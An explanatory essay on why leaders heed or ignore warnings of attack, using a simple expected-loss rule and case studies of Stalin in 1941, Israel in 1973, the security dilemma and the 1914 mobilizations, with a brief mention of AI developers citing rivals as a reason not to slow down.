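# Fear of provocation and rival advantage as reasons leaders ignore warnings

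## How can leaders take a warning seriously and still not act on it?

Leaders sometimes receive a warning of grave danger, give it some credence, and still hold back because they fear that acting on it would itself bring danger or loss. In the spring of 1941 Joseph Stalin forbade any step that Germany could read as a provocation, and in June Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In October 1973 Israel called up its reserves hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, but did not strike first for fear of losing American support. In the 2020s AI companies and governments have declined to slow down despite warnings about the most capable AI systems, arguing that a rival firm or China might take the lead.

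Scholars of intelligence have studied the military form of this problem for decades, mostly by examining surprise attacks. *Strategic Surprise* (Gat, 2024) lists thirteen twentieth-century attempts to open a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that all of them worked. In almost every case, the victim could see the attacker's forces gathering beforehand. Betts's *Surprise Attack*, a study of mid-century cases including Pearl Harbor and the Korean War, blames political leaders for not believing warnings rather than intelligence services for failing to give them.

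### Warning, response and the gap between them

A warning is a report or argument, made to someone able to act, that serious harm is likely unless someone does something about it. The response is whatever the recipient does, from a quiet precaution to a mobilization (calling up reserves and moving forces to a war footing) or a preemptive strike (attacking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent). For an AI developer, the most drastic response is a halt. The warning-response gap is the failure to act in time on a warning one has received.

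The idea of a gap between warning and response, in which a warning arrives but prevention does not follow, owes much to George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York on heading off conflicts early. Specialists in preventive diplomacy disagreed about the field's scope but agreed that prevention has no chance without early warning.

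*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a chain of events that the strategist Thomas Mahnken drew up. An enemy does something, which intelligence services either notice or miss. Analysts then interpret the information rightly or wrongly. Decision-makers receive that interpretation and choose whether to act, and if they act, they may still do the wrong thing. The warning-response gap concerns the decision-makers' part of the chain.

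A warning that leaders don't act on is not always a failure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead grades them on five levels, from full success to complete failure. The grades cover three dimensions: analytical (whether the warning was accurate and timely), process (whether it reached the right people) and political (whether those people were receptive). A warning can succeed politically even if leaders reject it, as long as they considered it and dismissed it on its substance. Ikani also points out that a warning that works may later look like a false alarm, because the response prevented the harm.

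The typology does not settle the case that matters most here, in which a leader understands and believes a warning but does nothing because some other aim weighs more. On Ikani's scale, this could count as a success, because the leader considered the warning on its merits. It could also count as a complete failure, which includes cases where leaders understand the threat but do not deal with it because of overriding foreign policy priorities. Choosing between the two requires judging whether the competing aim was worth the risk.

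### Three ways of not acting

The simplest reason is that the leader thinks the warning is wrong, often with good reason. Wars are rare, so anyone who predicts peace every day will be right almost every day. Gat quotes Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, comparing a red parrot that forecasts war every day with a blue one that always forecasts peace. After thousands of days, few people would listen to the red parrot. Even an army massing on the border may be there for an exercise, because the other side fears an attack, or to frighten a neighbor into a concession. In 1990 the United States and Kuwait took Iraq's buildup for pressure over a disputed oil field.

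Leaders also judge a warning by the record of whoever gives it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies told allied governments that the invasion was coming, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced. Ikani traces much of their doubt to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier.

Other leaders neither believe nor disbelieve a warning, and wait for firmer evidence. In *Strategic Warning*, Cynthia Grabo describes a widely held idea that evidence improves as an attack approaches, so the clearest warning will come last. Copple thinks military planners rely on this idea far too heavily. At one planning session, Copple watched American officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what an "unambiguous" warning of war would look like, and end up disagreeing more than when they started. Copple advises making plans that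 can be started on an ambiguous warning.

Other leaders accept that an attack may well be coming but judge that the response would be worse than the risk. Michael Handel, cited by Ikani, found that Israeli decision-makers were reluctant to mobilize in 1973 because mobilization might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would also hurt the economy. The run-up to the war in Ukraine may offer another case. A former American intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, complains that governments had an early and correct warning, yet imposed their heaviest sanctions and sharply increased arms deliveries only after Russian troops had crossed the border. But a government that hopes to deter an invasion by threatening sanctions has a reason to hold them back until the invasion happens.

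The consequences of heeding a warning can also affect whether leaders believe it. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes leaders who see no hope in diplomacy and expect their military position to decline. They may convince themselves that they can win a war now, because otherwise they would have to admit that their problem has no solution. Political psychologists call this a motivated bias, an error that comes from what a person needs to be true rather than from the difficulty of reading poor evidence. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein applied the idea to leaders who feel that they must challenge an adversary. The more necessary the challenge seems to these leaders, the more achievable it looks and the less they take in warnings against it.

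The bias would lead a leader to conclude that a warning of attack is probably false because responding to it would be ruinous, or would wreck a policy on which the leader has staked a great deal. Copple reports an analysis of this sort for the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Intelligence services produced clear warnings in all three cases, but American leaders largely failed to recognize them because the warnings conflicted with the policies they were pursuing.

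### Telling motivated bias from honest doubt

From outside, a leader who honestly doubts a warning looks much like one who needs it to be false, because both say the evidence is weak. Knowing that the attack came does not help much either. Jervis distinguishes between judging a belief by how it turned out and judging it by how reasonable it was on the information available at the time, and the two judgments often disagree. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office when Hitler took power, read Hitler correctly, but it is not clear that he had better evidence or reasoning than the colleagues who read Hitler wrongly. Beliefs stated as probabilities are even harder to judge, since someone who puts the chance of peace at nine in ten has not made a mistake merely because war breaks out once.

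Better evidence comes from how the leader formed the belief and what changed it. Honest doubt should shift with new information about the enemy, while motivated disbelief should weaken when a response with fewer drawbacks becomes available and harden when the leader has more to lose by acting. Another sign of motivated disbelief is a double standard, as when a leader accepts thin reports that the enemy is bluffing but demands certainty from reports that it is not. It also helps to find someone who saw the same reports but would not have borne the consequences of responding. If that person was alarmed and the leader was calm, fear of those consequences becomes a likelier explanation, although the two may simply have had different views of the enemy.

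It also matters whether leaders formed their beliefs before or after they acted, and the record often leaves this unclear. Jervis notes that some people have no settled view at first and develop one to fit what they have already done. Leaders also say things they do not believe in order to influence others. A public statement that no attack is coming is therefore poor evidence that a leader disbelieved the warning, especially when the leader wants to avoid alarming the enemy. Private orders and secret preparations are better evidence of what the leader believed.

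Gat doubts that bias explains much. If every attempted surprise succeeded, differences in the victims' personalities or open-mindedness cannot explain who was caught off guard. This is a fair objection to blaming one stubborn leader or one closed-minded staff. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the drawbacks of acting on a warning distort leaders' judgment, since nearly every government that considers mobilizing faces some drawback, and a pressure common to all the victims could help produce the same result in every case. Gat's list also includes only attacks that took place, with no false alarms, so it cannot show how often the doubters were right.

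### What a response can cost

Three costs come up again and again in the cases from 1941 to the present, and they arise in different ways.

- **Provocation** is a defensive step that makes the adversary more likely to attack, or gives it a pretext. The adversary has to notice the step and react to it. (In the related security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so that both arm.)
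- **Blame** falls on a country that seems to have started the fight. The cost comes from a third party, usually an ally or supplier, which may withhold help that the country will need once the war begins.
- **Rival advantage** is the gain a competitor makes if one side holds back and the competitor does not. The competitor need not react to anything. It only has to carry on.

These risks fall on a country or a company, but the person deciding also faces personal risks, which can favor inaction too. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief argues that an official who acts on a false alarm visibly loses political capital and gains a reputation for crying wolf, while the consequences of ignoring a true warning are spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but such personal risks may discourage action even when the national interest plainly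 favors a response.

### A simple decision rule

Whether a feared cost justifies doing nothing depends on how it compares with the danger. A small piece of arithmetic makes the comparison explicit. Let p0 be the chance of attack if the country does not respond, and p1 the chance if it does. Let L0 be the loss if the attack finds the country unprepared, and L1 the loss if it finds the country prepared. C is the cost of responding, which the country pays whether or not an attack comes. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p0 × L0. Responding has an expected loss of p1 × L1, plus C. The country should therefore respond if

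p1 × L1 + C < p0 × L0

In an invented example, L0 = 100, L1 = 50, C = 5 and p1 = 0.8. Preparation halves the damage, but the response is highly provocative because it brings the chance of attack to 80 percent. The expected loss from responding is then 0.8 × 50 + 5 = 45, however likely an attack would otherwise have been.

| Chance of attack without a response (p0) | Expected loss without a response | Expected loss with a response | Better choice |
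|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 45 | Respond |
| 0.2 | 20 | 45 | Hold back |

In the first row, leaders are right to fear provocation, since responding raises the chance of war from 60 to 80 percent. Responding is still the better choice, because an attack was likely anyway and the country is much better off meeting it prepared. In the second row, responding turns an improbable war into a probable one, and preparation does not save enough to make up for that.

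If C is zero, provocation is the only reason to hold back. The country should then do so only if responding multiplies the chance of attack by more than preparation divides the loss. In this example preparation halves the loss, so the response would have to more than double the chance of attack, which is impossible if that chance is already one half or more. Fear of provocation alone can therefore justify inaction only if attack is unlikely without a response and much more likely with one. If preparation instead cut the loss from 100 to 20, the chance of attack would have to rise more than fivefold. A positive C makes the required increase smaller. With C at 5 and the chance of attack without a response (p0) at 0.2, holding back is better if the chance with a response (p1) is above 0.3, compared with 0.4 when C is zero.

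Blame and rival advantage mostly affect C, which has no upper limit. This makes them harder to bound than provocation, whose effect is limited because a probability cannot exceed one. Suppose that a response provokes nobody, and p0 and p1 are both 0.6. The expected loss is then 30 plus C from responding and 60 from doing nothing, so any C above 30 favors inaction even though the harm is more likely than not. An argument from rival advantage therefore depends heavily on how large the competitor's gain would be and how much harm it would do. However, an ally that withholds weapons also raises L1, and a rival's lead may also change the chance of the original harm.

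The rule compares doing nothing with one particular response, but leaders can choose among several, each with its own p1, L1 and C. According to a piece in The Cipher Brief, its author led a corporate intelligence team in early 2022 that also expected the invasion of Ukraine, and the company moved its people before the invasion began. Moving employees provokes no army and costs little compared with a war, so the comparison clearly favored acting. A government that rules out full mobilization as too provocative still has to repeat the comparison for smaller steps. Delay also changes the figures, because defenses take time to organize, and a response that would have halved the loss on Monday may reduce it very little by Friday.

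A leader has to guess p0 and p1, and motivated bias can distort either guess. If the true chance of attack without a response is 0.6, the figures in the table are 45 for acting and 60 for holding back, which favors acting. A leader who dreads responding, and therefore puts the chance at 0.4, will compare 45 with 40 and hold back. The arithmetic will be correct, and the leader may sincerely believe that prudence required holding back.

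## What did Stalin refuse to do in 1941 for fear of provoking Germany?

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, and within weeks they had divided Poland between them. Germany defeated France in 1940 but failed to defeat Britain. That December Hitler issued *Directive No. 21* (1940), the secret order to prepare Operation Barbarossa, an invasion of the Soviet Union. By the following spring German divisions were gathering along the Soviet border in numbers too large to hide.

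Stalin let the Red Army call up some reservists and move troops west in response to the German buildup. But he would not order general mobilization, let the border troops take up combat positions, strike first, or have German reconnaissance planes shot down. Late on 21 June he agreed to put the border troops on alert, but this came too late to help most of them.

### Warnings whose dates kept passing

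Soviet intelligence had agents well placed to see the invasion coming. Hill (2010), in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*, describes two in Berlin, "Starshina" at air force headquarters and "Korsikanets" in the economics ministry. At the end of April Starshina reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack, though neither man could give a date. The same month Stalin received a letter from Winston Churchill about German tank divisions moving between Romania and southern Poland, which the British had learned about by decrypting German signals. In March Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, had attributed talk of a spring war to British and German disinformation. By 5 May he counted 103 to 107 German divisions positioned against the Soviet Union.

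David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, documents the reports in *What Stalin Knew* (2005). Reviewing the book, the CIA historian Donald Steury (2006) cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Steury thinks Murphy accepts some of them too readily, such as the German troop movements in July 1940, which may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

Many of the warnings named a date for the attack. In *Stalin: Waiting for Hitler* (2017), excerpted by Weapons and Warfare, the historian Stephen Kotkin counts at least fourteen that had passed. A report sent in December 1940 gave March 1941, and later ones gave 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June, among others. By 21 June the only forecasts still open were 22–25 June and "June 21 or 22", the second from a telegram sent from Sofia on 20 June and now in a collection of the Presidential Library in Russia. Stalin expected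 war with Germany sooner or later but doubted it would come in 1941. If the border stayed quiet for a few more weeks, it would be too late in the year to start a campaign.

Because earlier predicted dates for the attack had passed without one, it was fair to doubt the next date. There was less reason to doubt that Germany would attack at all, since its divisions stayed in place and more kept arriving.

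Even so, the intelligence was less clear than it looks in hindsight. According to *Канун войны* ("The Eve of War"), by the Russian military historian Viktor Gavrilov, the reports on when Germany would attack were fairly accurate, though full of reservations. The reports on where it would attack wrongly pointed to Ukraine, while the main blow fell farther north, in Belarus. At the start of June Golikov's analysts counted 120 to 122 German divisions facing the Soviet Union, but they also counted 122 to 126 facing Britain, so Germany seemed to have split its army about evenly between the two. According to Kotkin, 154 German divisions stood against the Soviet Union on the eve of the invasion.

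### The plan to strike first

On 5 May Stalin told graduating officers that the Red Army had modernized and must now shift from defense to offense. By 15 May Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, the defense commissar, and General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, had drafted a plan for a preemptive strike. They argued that the German army was already fully mobilized and could attack by surprise before Soviet forces finished deploying, so the Red Army should attack first, while the Germans were still forming up. It would hit the German forces southeast of Warsaw and then try to encircle those farther north by seizing Poland and East Prussia.

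Stalin never ordered the attack, but how he turned the plan down is less certain. Hill reports that he rejected the idea "in fairly sharp terms" before he had received the text, but the evidence is testimony attributed to Zhukov after the war. Even the full version of Zhukov's memoirs does not mention the plan, although he was at least its joint author. Fear of provocation was not the only possible reason to refuse. Many Soviet units were short of men, equipment and supplies, and Hill doubts that an attack would have achieved much. When the Red Army tried to forestall a German offensive near Kharkov in May 1942, with fewer logistical difficulties, it arguably made the Germans' task easier.

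The draft has also been used to support a much larger claim, that Stalin was about to invade Germany and Hitler attacked just before he could. A former Soviet staff officer writing as "Viktor Suvorov" has argued this since 1985, pointing to the mass of Soviet troops near the border and to a military doctrine that favored attack over defense. Gorodetsky (1989), in *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion*, treats the German "preventive strike" as a legend. The main reply to Suvorov is that the Red Army of 1941 was in no condition for a grand offensive, which few historians dispute. Soviet war plans were also based on the enemy attacking first and the Red Army then counterattacking, which explains both the doctrine and the forward deployment. The German high command did not expect a Soviet attack either. Steury quotes General Franz Halder, the chief of the German general staff, explaining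 the invasion: "we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking."

### The requests of June

The best-known account of Stalin's refusal comes from Zhukov's memoirs. Zhukov writes that on 13 June Timoshenko telephoned Stalin to ask for permission to put the border troops on alert and begin moving them to their positions. Stalin put him off. When Zhukov and Timoshenko raised the matter in person the next day, Stalin answered that they were proposing mobilization and that this meant war. Gavrilov also reports that the defense commissariat asked for such measures a few days before the invasion, but his source is another recollection by Zhukov, so it does not corroborate the first.

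Hill suspects that Zhukov exaggerated how far he contradicted Stalin. Zhukov also enforced Stalin's policy himself. On 11 June the General Staff told the border commands not to occupy the forefield, the strip between the frontier and the main fortifications, without a special order. When troops in Ukraine were ordered into it anyway, Zhukov had the move cancelled. In his telegrams he warned that it could provoke the Germans into an armed clash, and he demanded to know who had given the order. His account could still be true, since a chief of staff may argue with a decision in private and then carry it out.

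Other testimony shows that commanders did ask and that Moscow refused. General Fomin, who headed operations in the Western Special Military District in Belarus, recalled in 1956 that the district's commander, Dmitry Pavlov, had asked to man the field fortifications along the border. On 20 June the General Staff replied that Timoshenko would not allow it because it might provoke the Germans. Whatever Timoshenko had said to Stalin a week earlier, he was now passing on Stalin's reasoning as his own.

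The Soviet government publicly denied that there was any danger. On 13 June 1941, Moscow radio broadcast a statement by TASS, the state news agency, and newspapers printed it the next day. In it, the government said that Germany had made no demands, that both countries were keeping to the pact, and that rumors of a German attack were baseless. It suggested that the German troops in the east had come for reasons unconnected with the Soviet Union, and it called reports of Soviet war preparations lies and provocations. *Moscow's Denial* (1941), a newspaper report of the broadcast, includes a passage linking the rumors to the return to London of Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador to Moscow.

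The statement gave Berlin a chance to say what it wanted. Kotkin calls it a gambit that fell flat. Molotov, the foreign commissar, then asked to visit Berlin, and the Germans put him off. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, called the request naive in his diary on 18 June. A senior official at the German foreign ministry wrote that the main worry was that a generous last-minute Soviet gesture would upset the German plan.

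Stalin showed the same restraint in the air. According to the notes in an English translation of the TASS statement, German reconnaissance planes made more than 200 flights deep into Soviet territory between the summer of 1940 and the invasion, always over military and defense sites. One plane that had to land was carrying aerial cameras. Soviet forces had orders not to shoot the intruders down, and Soviet planes were not to fly within six miles of the border. Stalin probably had another motive besides fear of an incident. Kotkin describes him letting the Germans photograph Soviet bases, and even inviting them to tour aircraft and tank factories, to show them how strong the Red Army was. On 20 and 21 June alone, German planes crossed the border about 60 times. Moscow responded by telling its ambassador in Berlin on 21 June to deliver a protest note to Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign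 minister. Ribbentrop had deliberately left town, and that evening the Soviet embassy was still telephoning the foreign ministry every half hour.

### What Stalin allowed

Stalin did approve a good deal of preparation in May and June, most of it in secret.

- About 800,000 reservists joined the divisions in the west and the formations behind them. A full mobilization would have called up about 5 million. The government presented the call-up as part of large exercises.
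- From late April the army moved units west from the Far East, Siberia and the Urals. It sent the 16th Army to Ukraine and the 22nd to Belarus. Of the forces due from the Far East and the region around Lake Baikal, Gavrilov finds that only about half had set off by 22 June.
- On 12 June Timoshenko ordered rifle divisions in the rear of the border districts to move up toward the frontier. They were short of trucks and moved very slowly.
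- In the last days before the invasion the army began camouflaging airfields, tank parks and warehouses. On 19 June it told the staff in Belarus to open a wartime command post by the evening of the 22nd.
- On 21 June the Politburo grouped four armies assembling farther back, along the Dnieper and Western Dvina rivers, into a strategic reserve.

By 22 June these measures had brought Soviet strength in the west to about 2.9 million men, short of the 6.5 million the mobilization plan called for there.

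Stalin refused a full call-up and refused to let the troops already near the border take up the positions they were supposed to fight from. As Kotkin puts it, only one of the two armies on the frontier had taken up its firing positions.

### The night of 21 June

On the last day before the invasion, Stalin began to take small precautions. At about 2 p.m. he told the general commanding the Moscow district to bring the capital's antiaircraft defenses to 75 percent readiness. At about 5 p.m. he ordered Moscow's local party secretaries to stay at their posts. Two hours later a Soviet spy in the German embassy slipped out to report that everyone there expected war that night. Stalin was meeting with Timoshenko and others at the time, but according to Kotkin they decided nothing significant.

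Zhukov then telephoned to report that another German soldier had crossed the border and warned of an invasion within hours. Stalin summoned Zhukov and called Timoshenko back, and the two reached his office at 8:50 p.m. Kotkin believes they pressed for general mobilization. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter over to start a conflict. Timoshenko said they believed the man, and proposed putting the troops on the western border on high alert. This exchange, too, comes from Zhukov's memoirs. He and Timoshenko had brought a draft order, and a version of it went out that night as Directive No. 1.

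In the directive they warned the border commands that the Germans might attack on 22 or 23 June. Troops were to man the firing points on the frontier, disperse their aircraft to field airfields and ready their air defenses. But the commands were not to respond to provocations that could cause major complications, or to call up more reservists. They could take "no other measures" without special orders, in the historian Earl Ziemke's translation.

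The army commanders in Belarus received these instructions between 2:25 and 2:35 a.m. German guns opened fire between about 3:30 and 4. At the headquarters of the 10th Army, near Bialystok, the order arrived after the fighting had begun. Commanders in the Baltic district had made the order even more cautious. They told their armies to occupy defensive positions in secret, but to issue no live ammunition and not to shoot if the Germans staged a provocation. A corps commander there who reported the attack at 4 a.m. was told to hold his fire, but his men fired back without permission. In Belarus the district command waited until 5:25 to order its armies to fight. After the German ambassador handed Molotov a note that amounted to a declaration of war, Stalin still asked whether German generals might be acting on their own.

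### What an earlier alert could have saved

The Soviet air force lost more than 1,200 aircraft on 22 June. The command in Belarus, now renamed the Western Front, lost 738, almost 40 percent of its fleet, including 528 on the ground. German pilots raided 66 airfields. They found their targets easily because months of reconnaissance flights had shown where the forward airfields were.

An alert a few days earlier would probably have saved many of these planes. Crews could have dispersed and camouflaged some and had others ready to take off. But it could not have saved them all, because there was not enough room to disperse them. According to Gavrilov, the new western territories had about half the airfields the air force needed. Every regiment should have had two or three fields to itself, but two-fifths of them shared a field with another regiment, which put more than 120 planes on each shared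 field.

The units assigned to hold the frontier lived 10 to 50 kilometers behind it and needed three to nine hours, sometimes more, to reach their positions. On 22 June they had half an hour at best. Only 14 of the 57 first-line divisions got into place and joined the battle that day. In Brest, one tank division lost most of its tanks and a fifth of its men while trying to leave its barracks. Even one day's warning would have made a large difference to these units, and it would not have required general mobilization.

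Some units did get that extra time. Shortly before the invasion, Pavlov sent his armies' artillery away to distant firing ranges, but General Vasily Kuznetsov of the 3rd Army, near Grodno, kept his guns. He was running a border defense exercise, so one of his corps was already in position with its artillery when the Germans attacked. Units that had raised their readiness beforehand generally met the attack in better order. Being ready helped Kuznetsov's men fight, but the Germans soon broke through next to his army and went around its flank, and he reported that he had no reserves left to stop them.

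Larger weaknesses would have remained whatever Stalin had ordered in June. The General Staff had placed its strongest forces in Ukraine, where Stalin expected the main attack. Builders had finished only about a quarter of the planned fortifications. Only one of the 29 mechanized corps had its full complement of tanks. Zhukov later admitted that the armed forces had been too weak to repel the first massed blows. Hill nevertheless judges that if even part of the army had been deployed defensively and at proper readiness, far more Soviet troops could have worn down the Germans before being overrun.

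Some gaps in Soviet defenses were not due to Stalin's ban. German tanks crossed the Bug River on intact bridges, and saboteurs cut the telephone lines that Soviet staffs depended on. Local commanders could have done more to prepare the bridges for demolition, lay mines and guard the lines, measures that would have been hard to mistake for preparations to attack.

### Why Stalin held back

Fear of provocation best explains why Stalin approved measures that could pass for exercises but refused those that German observers would recognize as final preparations for war. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing loading or unloading, and asked whether to detain them. Stalin let them go because, Kotkin writes, Hitler could have used their detention to justify war.

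Stalin also worried about German generals who wanted war more than Hitler did. He thought they had forced Hitler to act once before, in Poland in 1939, when German troops advanced past the line agreed with Moscow. Decades later Molotov defended the policy to an interviewer, saying that the slightest excuse would have brought the attack sooner. Molotov was not a neutral judge, since he had helped make the policy, but his account fits the orders of the time.

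Avoiding provocation makes sense only if the other side has not already decided to attack. Stalin had some reasons to think that Hitler had not. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and in 1941 Britain was still undefeated. Germany was also short of raw materials and was getting many of them from the Soviet Union under the pact. Kotkin grants all of this. Stalin's error was to assume that Hitler would also see these as reasons not to attack.

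Britain stood to gain if Germany turned east. Gavrilov relates that on 18 April Cripps gave the Soviet government a memorandum suggesting that, if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might be tempted to make peace and leave Germany free to expand eastward. The next day Cripps delivered Churchill's letter about the German tank divisions. On 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew to Britain on his own initiative to seek a peace deal, and the British government said almost nothing about it.

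Roberts (2018), in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, concludes that Stalin was right to suspect a British scheme. The British wanted to draw him into conflict with Hitler and spread rumors that Hess was seeking an alliance against the Soviet Union. When they later passed on real warnings, Stalin did not believe them.

This was a good reason to discount what the British told him, but not what his own agents reported, so he extended the theory to cover them. Any warning could then count as further proof of the plot. When his ambassador in Berlin finally reported that an invasion was imminent, Stalin apparently concluded that British agents had misled the man. When he received a report on 21 June that Germany would attack the next day, he wrote on it that this was an English provocation and that its author should be found and punished.

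The Germans offered Stalin a more comforting explanation for the troops on his border by spreading a story that Hitler would present an ultimatum before attacking, perhaps for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Moscow heard this from a double agent, but also from Starshina and Korsikanets, who were also reporting the invasion plans. The sequence was familiar to Stalin, who had made demands of Finland before attacking it in 1939. An ultimatum would give him time to bargain or mobilize. When Molotov (1941) announced the invasion on the radio, he complained at once that Germany had attacked "without any claims having been presented".

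Many British officials also expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before attacking, some even after reading decrypted German war orders. They would not have faced the consequences of a Soviet mobilization, so their mistake suggests that the idea was convincing in itself. Stalin had less excuse by mid-June, when his intelligence services were reporting that Germany might attack without making any demands.

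Murphy gives more weight to two letters from Hitler to Stalin that appeared in Russian publications. In them Hitler says he moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain, and he gives his word of honor that he will not attack. According to a review on HistoryNet, Murphy thinks these letters, the second dated 14 May, explain why Stalin held out. Steury finds them hard to dismiss but allows that others may doubt they are genuine. They are a weak basis for explaining the whole policy, especially since the rumors of an ultimatum account for much the same belief.

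Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott's 2017 book on intelligence failure instead attributes Stalin's conduct to paranoia, trust in Hitler and a strong need for certainty. Roberts rejects all three explanations, and he is more convincing than they are about trust, because a leader who trusted Hitler would not have secretly called up 800,000 men and moved whole armies toward the German border. Gabriel Gorodetsky reads the forward deployment as a show of force, meant to make Germany think twice while the Red Army reorganized. That reading also fits the factory tours and the tolerance of German spy planes better than trust does.

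Fear of Stalin affected the people around him. Zhukov recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong could expect to be taken away by Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police. Ivan Proskurov, who had headed military intelligence in 1939 and 1940 and insisted on telling Stalin the truth, was shot in October 1941. His replacement, Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not suit Stalin, and his career flourished. This behavior was deliberate, not a misreading of evidence, and is the subject of Levy and Bar-Joseph's *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (2009). But it explains only part of the failure. As Roberts points out, plenty of contrary intelligence still reached Stalin, including a mid-June report from Starshina that he dismissed with an obscenity. No one was willing to press the point after he had rejected it.

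Historians disagree most about how Stalin judged his own army. He did not expect it to be ready until 1942, and Molotov later gave the date as 1943. It had about 25,000 tanks, but only about 1,800 were modern heavy or medium models. Stalin had purged the officer corps, and only about half of the serving officers had completed a military school. Kotkin argues that because Stalin had so little confidence in this army, he desperately needed the ultimatum story to be true. If so, this was a motivated bias, in which Stalin judged war less likely because it would be so dangerous.

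Roberts attributes Stalin's behavior to complacency rather than the dread Kotkin describes. In his view, Stalin thought he could misjudge the date of the attack without serious harm, because he and his generals expected the border troops to hold the Germans while the rest of the army deployed and struck back. In terms of the decision rule, Stalin underestimated the chance of attack in Kotkin's account and the loss from being caught unprepared in Roberts's.

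The war plans support Roberts on this point. The General Staff assumed a period of fighting near the border before the main forces met, and it had no plan for a sudden invasion by an army already in position. But Stalin's dread was real too, at least by June. Nikita Khrushchev, who was in Moscow until the 20th, remembered him wondering whether the army could cope. Timoshenko and Zhukov had also challenged the assumption about time in their plan of 15 May, where they wrote that Germany could strike before the Red Army had deployed. If Zhukov's later testimony is right, Stalin rejected their proposal before he saw the page with this warning.

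## When is it reasonable to fear that preparing for an attack will provoke it?

Stalin's fear was misplaced in 1941, but defensive preparations can help cause a war that neither side wants. The risk depends mostly on the adversary's intentions and on how much either side would gain by striking first.

### The security dilemma

People can usually protect themselves from crime without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets. States seldom have such harmless options. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces the security dilemma to this difference, arguing that a state's defenses often threaten other states even when it doesn't intend them to.

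Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping. A navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British objected that it could only be meant for use against them. Jervis thinks they were right that the German fleet was an anti-British weapon, but that they overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to the Germans.

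The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't know they are in one. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that the new NATO treaty threatened no one but aggressors. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be evidence of Soviet aggression.

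Jervis developed two models of how governments misjudge each other and end up at war. In the spiral model, both sides would rather not fight, but each takes the other's preparations as a sign of hostility and responds with more of its own. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor, and the other's restraint encourages it because it concludes that its victim will not resist. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare note that firmness and conciliation can each make matters worse when used in the wrong situation. Calling up reserves might frighten a nervous neighbor into attacking, but not calling them up might tempt one that was looking for an opportunity.

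A leader often cannot tell whether he is facing an aggressor or a state that fears attack, and knowing about the security dilemma does not solve this problem. Many British leaders of the 1930s had concluded that misunderstanding helped cause the First World War. Jervis argues that this belief inclined them to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. That policy would have been appropriate if Germany had been content with its borders.

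### The fear of being struck first

Two governments that both prefer peace may still fight if each suspects that the other is about to strike. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980, in a chapter first published as a paper in 1958) compares them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

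Schelling built a simple game to test whether such fears feed on each other until even a small suspicion leads to war. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality, and both sides know what that chance is.

Let p be the chance that the other side attacks in this way. Holding back is worth 1 − 1.5p on average, and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5p, so holding back is better if p is below one half. If p is above one half for either side, the other side will attack, and since both can work this out, both attack. Schelling found that small fears do not gradually grow into large ones among players who calculate correctly, though he allowed that real people who think a situation is explosive may attack for that reason.

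The threshold depends heavily on the value of surprise. If a lone attacker got 0.9 and its victim −0.9, holding back would be better only while p, the chance that the other side attacks, was below one in ten. A country can therefore make war more likely by appearing readier to attack, which raises its adversary's estimate of p. Protecting its forces can make war less likely by reducing what an adversary would gain from surprise, but some preparations both protect forces and make a country look readier to attack.

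Jervis reaches a similar conclusion about whole armies. A state that fears war has a strong reason to strike first when attacking is easier than defending. When defending is easier, it does better to prepare to defend itself, and several states can do that at once without alarming one another.

### The mobilizations of July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of preparations that provoked a war. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia, with German support. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. Russia began preliminary measures on 25 and 26 July 1914, then ordered partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary on 29 July and general mobilization the next day. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

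In Van Evera's (1984) standard account, the mobilizations of 1914 set off reactions that led to war, though they were not themselves acts of war. Leaders believed that falling behind by a few days, or even hours, could decide the outcome. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned Austria-Hungary that every hour made the situation worse. The Prussian war minister was calmer, and at one point thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia.

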